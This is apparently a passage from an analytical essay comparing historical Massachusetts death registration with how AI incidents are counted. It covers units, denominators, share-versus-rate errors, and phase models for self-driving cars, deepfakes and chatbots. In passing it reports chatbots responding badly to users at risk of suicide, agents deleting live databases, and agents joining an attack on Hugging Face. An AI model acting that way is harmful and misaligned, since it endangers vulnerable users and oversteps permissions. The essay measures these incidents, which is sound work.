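Until the recoding is complete, a trend that crosses November 2024 could partly reflect the change of method. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and follows each theme's share of the coverage. Using shares helps account for the general growth in reporting about AI, but if the new method is better at finding some themes than others, a theme that the old method often missed would still appear to be growing. The OECD could test for this by publishing the old and new counts for each theme over the same months, so that readers could calculate the comparability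 ratios themselves.

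## What counts as one incident, and what to divide the count by

Massachusetts clerks had little trouble deciding what to count, because each person dies once. If a boiler explosion killed nine people, the clerks recorded nine deaths. AI faults have no such natural unit. When a translation system makes the same mistake for a million users, a record-keeper could count one fault, a million wrong translations, or the few people the mistake hurt.

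### Reports, incidents, variants and issues

The AI Incident Database has the most detailed counting rules. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell its editors to keep four things apart:

- a report, which is a single source such as a news story or a court filing
- an incident, which is a specific event or traceable episode in which an AI system played an important part in alleged harm or near harm
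- a variant, which is a separate event that repeats a known incident
- an issue, which is a danger that has not yet led to any such event

Suppose a newspaper reports that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance. The editors open an incident and attach the story to it. When a regulator later announces an investigation, they add the notice as a second report, and the count stays at one. The editors would classify a similar blockage by another of the company's cars, for the same reason, as a variant, and a researcher's proof that the cars could block an ambulance as an issue.

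*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposed that the database file repeats of an incident as variants, because each new incident takes an editor's time and creates more work for whoever classifies it. The rule also hides how often a failure happens, because filing fifty repeats as variants doesn't change the number of incidents. The total is therefore closer to a count of different failures than of harmful events.

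Scams are even harder to count. Suppose criminals clone a bank manager's voice and rob 300 customers. Under the guide, editors can treat the whole campaign as one incident. They can also open a second one for a single victim if that case has its own date, place or consequences worth finding separately, but they shouldn't open one for every target. The 300 thefts would appear as one or two incidents, whereas a register of deaths would list 300 deaths separately. If editors open the second incident, the total includes one victim twice.

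The rule for near misses also affects the total. An event qualifies as near harm if a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power in time, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. This rule is reasonable for a collection of failures, but a manufacturer that fits an automatic cut-off will have fewer recorded near misses even if its robots move dangerously as often as before.

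Counting reports instead of incidents changes how common different kinds of incident appear to be. In data that Abraham and colleagues took from the database, 75 incidents with self-driving cars had 565 reports, and 296 deepfake incidents had 1,114. There were almost four times as many deepfake incidents as self-driving car incidents, but only about twice as many reports, because journalists write more about each crash.

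Totals also depend on which collections an analyst combines. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three collections and counted an episode and any later lawsuits or investigations as one incident. They found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. The OECD's monitor supplied 6,129 of these, and the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository together supplied the other 2,872.

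Even the year of an incident can depend on convention. Atherton and McGregor prefer the date of the harmful event, then the date when harm first occurred, and use a report's publication date only as a last resort. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with company filings. They could date only 1,036 of them by when the harm began, and used the date in the database for the rest. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between a self-driving car incident and the reports about it, so the most recent months will usually look safer than they were.

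### One harm counted five ways

Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots in the United States encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2024 and 2025. They searched two incident collections and also estimated the frequency from usage figures. The growth from 2024 to 2025 depends almost entirely on what they counted.

| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
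| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harms described in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | At least 5,000 times |
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | Almost 10 times |
| Separate individual cases in the monitor's entries | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Conversations in which a chatbot responded badly (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

The large figure in the second row comes mainly from two entries that don't describe single events. One is about a statement by OpenAI on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other is about an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. A language model estimated how many harms each entry represented. In the OECD's monitor, most of the 77 entries repeated the same few cases and lawsuits or discussed the problem in general.

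An engineer needs to count distinct faults, since one repair may prevent thousands of harms, while a health official needs to count the people harmed. A register could serve both by keeping one record for each event and adding a field for the number of people harmed, which could be marked "unknown". The AI Incident Database's editors name the group that suffered, such as "elderly scam victims", but their guide lists no field for the group's size.

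### When a share rises and the risk falls

Agreeing on what counts as one incident makes a count possible, but the count needs a denominator to give a rate. In 1841, when the Massachusetts Medical Society gave up its plan to collect records of deaths itself, it lacked a denominator. Anyone who collects AI incidents from the news lacks one too.

The state could divide its count of deaths by the population recorded in the federal census, which was taken every ten years. Gutman notes that members of Congress, city officials and the American Statistical Association criticised the 1840 census. Officials prepared the 1850 census more carefully. Some people in Massachusetts wanted the state to take its own census in 1855 rather than wait for the next federal one.

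Boston's records show how much a census adds. In 1841 Shattuck, in *The Vital Statistics of Boston*, divided each year's deaths by the city's population, which he estimated for the years between censuses by adding the same number each year. Deaths, not counting stillbirths, rose 41 per cent, from an average of 813 a year in 1811 to 1820 to 1,147 a year in 1821 to 1830. But the city had grown just as fast, and the yearly death rate went from 2.09 to 2.05 per cent. Someone with only the burial records would have thought Boston was becoming much more dangerous.

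Writers on mortality who lacked population figures often gave each disease's share of all deaths. A share is easy to calculate from a register alone, but it can rise while the risk falls. Suppose a town of 10,000 people has 200 deaths one year, 20 of them from scarlatina. The next year a clean water supply prevents many other deaths, and the town has 120, of which 15 are from scarlatina. Scarlatina's share of deaths has risen from 10% to 12.5%, even though fewer people died of it.

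| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths | 200 | 120 |
| Scarlatina deaths | 20 | 15 |
| Scarlatina's share of deaths | 10 per cent | 12.5 per cent |
| Scarlatina deaths per 1,000 people | 2 | 1.5 |

A resident was less likely to die of scarlatina in the second year, but scarlatina accounted for a larger share of deaths because the death rate from other causes fell faster.

Some shares of deaths can safely be compared. The Massachusetts Legislature's committee of 1849 found that 6.46 per cent of Boston's deaths in the 1830s fell in June and 10.74 per cent in September, and concluded that mortality was about 66 per cent greater in September. That conclusion is sound because both months have 30 days and nearly the same people were alive in each. The committee was wrong to apply the same reasoning to scarlatina, treating the disease's 7.96 per cent share of Boston's deaths as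 a measure of its force.

By 1869 the yearly report of the Secretary of the Commonwealth included rates of birth, marriage and death. AI incident statistics still consist largely of shares. In the MIT labels, for instance, the share of fraud and scams has grown. That could happen even if each use of AI had become less likely to end in fraud, if other failures had declined faster or reporters had lost interest in those failures.

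### Average ages of 12½ and 37½

The committee made a worse mistake with ages. The average age at death was 12½ years in Boston's Catholic burials and 37½ in Franklin County, in western Massachusetts. Since 37½ is three times 12½, the committee concluded that the "force of mortality" was 200 per cent greater among the Catholics.

The average age at death depends on the ages of the living as well as on the dangers they face. A congregation full of young families will bury many infants and few old people because of its members' ages. Consider two hypothetical towns, each with 10,000 people, that have the same risks but different numbers of children. In both, 40 of every 1,000 children die each year, at an average age of 3, and 15 of every 1,000 adults die, at an average age of 55.

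| | Town with 8,000 children | Town with 2,000 children |
|---|---|---|
| Child deaths | 8,000 × 0.040 = 320 | 2,000 × 0.040 = 80 |
| Adult deaths | 2,000 × 0.015 = 30 | 8,000 × 0.015 = 120 |
| Average age at death | (320 × 3 + 30 × 55) / 350 = 7.5 | (80 × 3 + 120 × 55) / 200 = 34.2 |
| Deaths per 1,000 people | 35 | 20 |

Children face the same danger in both towns, and so do adults, yet by the committee's reasoning mortality would be about 360 per cent greater in the first town than in the second. The Catholics of Boston may well have had worse health than the farmers of Franklin County, but we can't tell from these averages.

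Shattuck, who chaired the committee, had less excuse than most for the error, because he had used census figures correctly for Boston eight years earlier and the committee's report had just criticised Wigglesworth's life tables for relying on deaths alone.

In the last row of the table, dividing by the whole population still makes the first town look 75 per cent more dangerous, because more of its people are at an age when death is common. A fair comparison has to compare children with children and adults with adults. An AI regulator who knew the total number of users would face the same problem if one chatbot had mostly teenage users and another mostly programmers.

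### Six phases for AI incidents

People want to know whether a kind of AI harm is getting worse, and they will accept weak evidence. In early 2026 a post on the AI Incident Database's blog described fraud with deepfakes as "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian reported this as a study's finding. Abraham and colleagues, who include the database's founder, recount this episode as self-criticism and propose a more careful way to make such claims.

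They borrow it from public health. Officials in an epidemic seldom know the true number of cases, but they can still judge whether a disease is spreading, at its peak or in decline, and act accordingly. For AI, Abraham and colleagues define six phases:

- No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, perhaps because nobody has looked.
- Rare occurrence: incidents are scattered, and the rate is very low.
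- Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents are growing faster than use of the system.
- Endemic and unmitigated: the rate has settled at a high level.
- Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm.
- Rare and mitigated: incidents are few and mild because precautions work.

Regulators could match their response to the phase. For instance, they might only monitor a type of incident while it is rare, and require reports and audits once it is expanding. A type of incident can also return to an earlier phase if a precaution stops working.

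To place incidents in a phase, Abraham and colleagues first adjust the counts for late reports. They then divide by some measure of use and, for deepfakes, also adjust for public attention, estimated from Google searches. They use fixed rules to assign each month a phase according to how high the result is and whether it is rising. All the later phases are defined by rates, so an inaccurate measure of use can put a month in the wrong phase.

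#### The test on California's roads

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check the method. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and their total self-driven miles every year. Abraham and colleagues applied the phase rules separately to these records and to the incidents in the AI Incident Database.

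The database and the state's collision counts hardly agreed. The database had at most four incidents in any month and none in 54 per cent of months, while the state had up to 22 collisions in a month. Months with more database incidents did not reliably have more collisions (the correlation was 0.123), and allowing for late news coverage made little difference. The rules assigned the same phase to both counts in 15.3 per cent of months, against 9.7 per cent expected by chance, which gives a Cohen's kappa of only 0.062.

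They also looked for dates at which the pattern of incidents changed. The state's records showed five such changes and the database showed three, but only two dates matched. The database did not show the change in April 2020, when the pandemic disrupted testing.

This is strong evidence against inferring crash trends from news stories. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the database's incidents seem to have included Teslas supervised by a person and some crashes outside California, neither of which belongs in the state's records. Abraham and colleagues also describe the period as 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. Still, the kappa was only 0.062, so correcting both problems is unlikely to produce good agreement.

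They then divided the database's incidents by the miles driven from December 2020 to November 2024. The monthly number of incidents was almost flat, but the number per million miles fell by about 0.023 a month, or roughly one incident per million miles over the four years. The cars may have become safer as they drove more, but the decline could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274). The incidents also still came from the news, so the rate would have fallen in the same way if reporters had begun to ignore minor collisions.

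#### What expert reading added

Abraham and colleagues concluded that formulas alone were not enough, and tried reading the incidents as a panel of experts might. They set aside the state's figures, excluded the Teslas and concentrated on California. They reasoned that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so a jump in incidents probably meant more driving.

On this basis they identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's first appearance in the records in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after the crash of October 2023. They report that these events accounted for two of the most important breaks in the statistical analysis. According to the abstract of a later version by Abraham and colleagues, expert reading found boundaries that the statistical analysis had missed.

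The result is encouraging but proves less than it seems to. The researchers read the news reports themselves, already knowing the industry's history and having seen the state's data. They also assumed that the cars' safety would not get worse, but whether it had is what a regulator would most want to know. They acknowledge that they identified changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was. In a proper test, outside experts would read the news reports without having seen the official figures.

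#### Deepfakes and the number of stars

No agency counts how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues used a substitute from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and mark projects they like with a star. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake projects, halving the weight of each star every two years because people abandon old tools.

After this adjustment, the risk signal jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of the data. The raw number of incidents didn't surge until 2023, so the adjusted figures appear to give almost a year's warning. Changing the rate at which stars lost their value, and several other settings, did not remove the jump.

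A finding can hold under all these changes and still use the wrong denominator. Stars measure programmers' interest, so they don't count a criminal who pays for a voice-cloning service. If such services spread in 2022, incidents would have risen faster than stars even though each use was no more likely to cause harm. Abraham and colleagues link the jump to the release of two tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both seem to have appeared only in 2023.

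The name of the phase was also partly a choice. The full set of six rules classified deepfakes since March 2022 as "endemic and mitigated", but the researchers preferred "endemic and unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had structurally reduced the risk. That judgement is defensible, but a minister who heard only the label might think it was based on the data alone.

Their comparison of the two cases is more convincing. A few companies with permits run the self-driving cars, so officials can order them to stop, as California did with Cruise. Thousands of people have copies of the deepfake software, and nobody can recall it. Two harms could be in the same phase and still need different laws.

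### Miles, users, queries and tasks

Mengesha and colleagues call the denominator "exposure" and define it as the opportunity for harm to occur. What counts as an opportunity depends on the system, and for most AI systems a company holds the exposure figure.

| Denominator | Where it fits best | Main weakness | Who controls the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | Self-driving cars | Some miles are more dangerous than others | Operators, who must report it to California |
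| Users | Harm that builds up over time | A heavy user counts the same as an occasional one | Chatbot companies |
| Queries | Wrong or dangerous answers | One long conversation counts many times | Chatbot companies |
| Agent tasks | Systems that act without supervision | Nobody has agreed where a task begins and ends | Developers and the businesses that use the agents |

#### Miles driven

Mileage is the best of these, since it is easy to measure and also available for human drivers. Without it, crash counts are little help in judging which cars are safe. In *Death by AI*, Tuovinen found well over 30 fatal accidents involving self-driving or partly self-driving cars in three public databases, and the vast majority involved Teslas. But Tuovinen warns that some makes are much more common than others, and that it was often unclear whether Tesla's Autopilot had been on.

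Dividing crashes by total miles can lead to a version of the average-age mistake. Suppose a company's cars crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles in cities. If the company moves from 20 per cent city driving to 80 per cent, its overall rate rises from 1.6 to 3.4 crashes per million miles, even though its cars are as safe as before on each kind of road. A regulator would therefore need the mileage for each kind of road, just as a statistician needs the population at each age.

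#### Users in crisis

The best-known figure for chatbots comes from OpenAI, which said in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues quote estimates of 300 million weekly users in January 2025 and about 850 million that December. If the share stayed the same, the number of people having such conversations each week rose from about 450,000 to almost 1.3 million.

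Many of these people would have been in crisis without ChatGPT, and some may have received good advice from it. The 0.15 per cent is therefore closer to a denominator than to a rate of harm, because it covers the people for whom a bad answer could be most dangerous.

Mengesha and colleagues applied the 0.15 per cent to their estimate of how many people in the United States used any chatbot, and got about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. OpenAI had also published results from testing its models on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. From these, the researchers estimated that about 60 per cent of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October.

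This gave 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, a rise of about two-thirds, while the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60 to 33 per cent. A newspaper could truthfully report either change. Mengesha and colleagues called the trend "mitigating", but gave this only a 58.6 per cent probability after allowing for their rough estimates of error.

The fall in risk mostly reflects OpenAI's own test results, averaged over the year. The researchers multiplied the number of conversations by OpenAI's failure rates to estimate the harm, then divided the harm by the number of conversations, so the conversations largely cancel out. OpenAI's tests used especially difficult conversations, so they may overstate how often ordinary ones go wrong. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots improved as ChatGPT did. As of May 2026, Google had published no comparable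 figure for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot.

OpenAI decides what counts as a sign of suicidal intent, how to detect it and whether to publish the result. It has said that small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably when an event is this rare. If it adopted a more sensitive detector, the reported share of users in crisis would rise even if the users had not changed. An outsider could correct for this only if OpenAI ran both detectors on the same conversations and published a comparability ratio, as statisticians do when they revise a list of diseases.

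#### Queries and agent tasks

Dividing harms by queries instead of users can reverse a trend. Suppose a chatbot causes 100 harms in a year in which a million people send it 100 million queries. The next year it causes 180 harms among 1.5 million people, who send 300 million queries. Harms per million users rise from 100 to 120, while harms per million queries fall from 1 to 0.6. The company could say its answers had become safer while a health official said its users were in more danger, and both would be right. A regulator should therefore choose the denominator before seeing the results.

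Agents make the unit even less certain. An agent might spend two minutes renaming a file or two days rewriting a program, and it may divide the work among hundreds of copies of itself. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. An analyst could count that attack as one incident or 700, and as one task or 700, but the rate would make sense only if both counts used the same unit.

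A better denominator is often the number of tasks in which a particular harm was possible. For deleted databases, this could be the number of sessions in which an agent had permission to delete live records. Researchers who replicate failures in a laboratory already have this number because they know how many sessions they ran. Companies could count such sessions from their logs, but the businesses that use agents often set the permissions, so perhaps no single company has the full count.

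### Who counts the living

In Massachusetts, town clerks reported the deaths and census-takers counted the living. A clerk who wanted his town to look healthy could leave out some deaths, but he couldn't inflate the population count. An AI company that reports both its own incidents and its own usage controls both parts of the rate.

California has dealt with part of this problem for self-driving cars by requiring companies to report their mileage and penalizing those that don't. It could similarly require usage reports for chatbots and agents. Companies must now report critical safety incidents with frontier models to the state, but they don't have to include how many people used the model or how often. A yearly usage report, broken down by age group and type of task, would embarrass a company less than a list of its failures, so companies might resist it less.

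Such a return would not help much with deliberate misuse. Criminals don't report how many calls they make with a cloned voice, and failed attempts mostly go unrecorded. For this reason, Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in either cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify the trend in voice-clone fraud only by dividing by a measure of the general population instead of the people targeted, and they consider this a weak denominator.

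Surveys are the nearest thing to a census here, because they don't depend on the companies or the criminals for information. Mengesha and colleagues cite one from October 2025 in which 35 per cent of American adults under 50 said that they used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. A government could ask a similar sample the same questions every year about which AI systems they used, how often, and whether anyone had tried to deceive them with a cloned voice. People would forget some of it and fail to recognise the best fakes, but their answers would give analysts a denominator that didn't come from an AI company.
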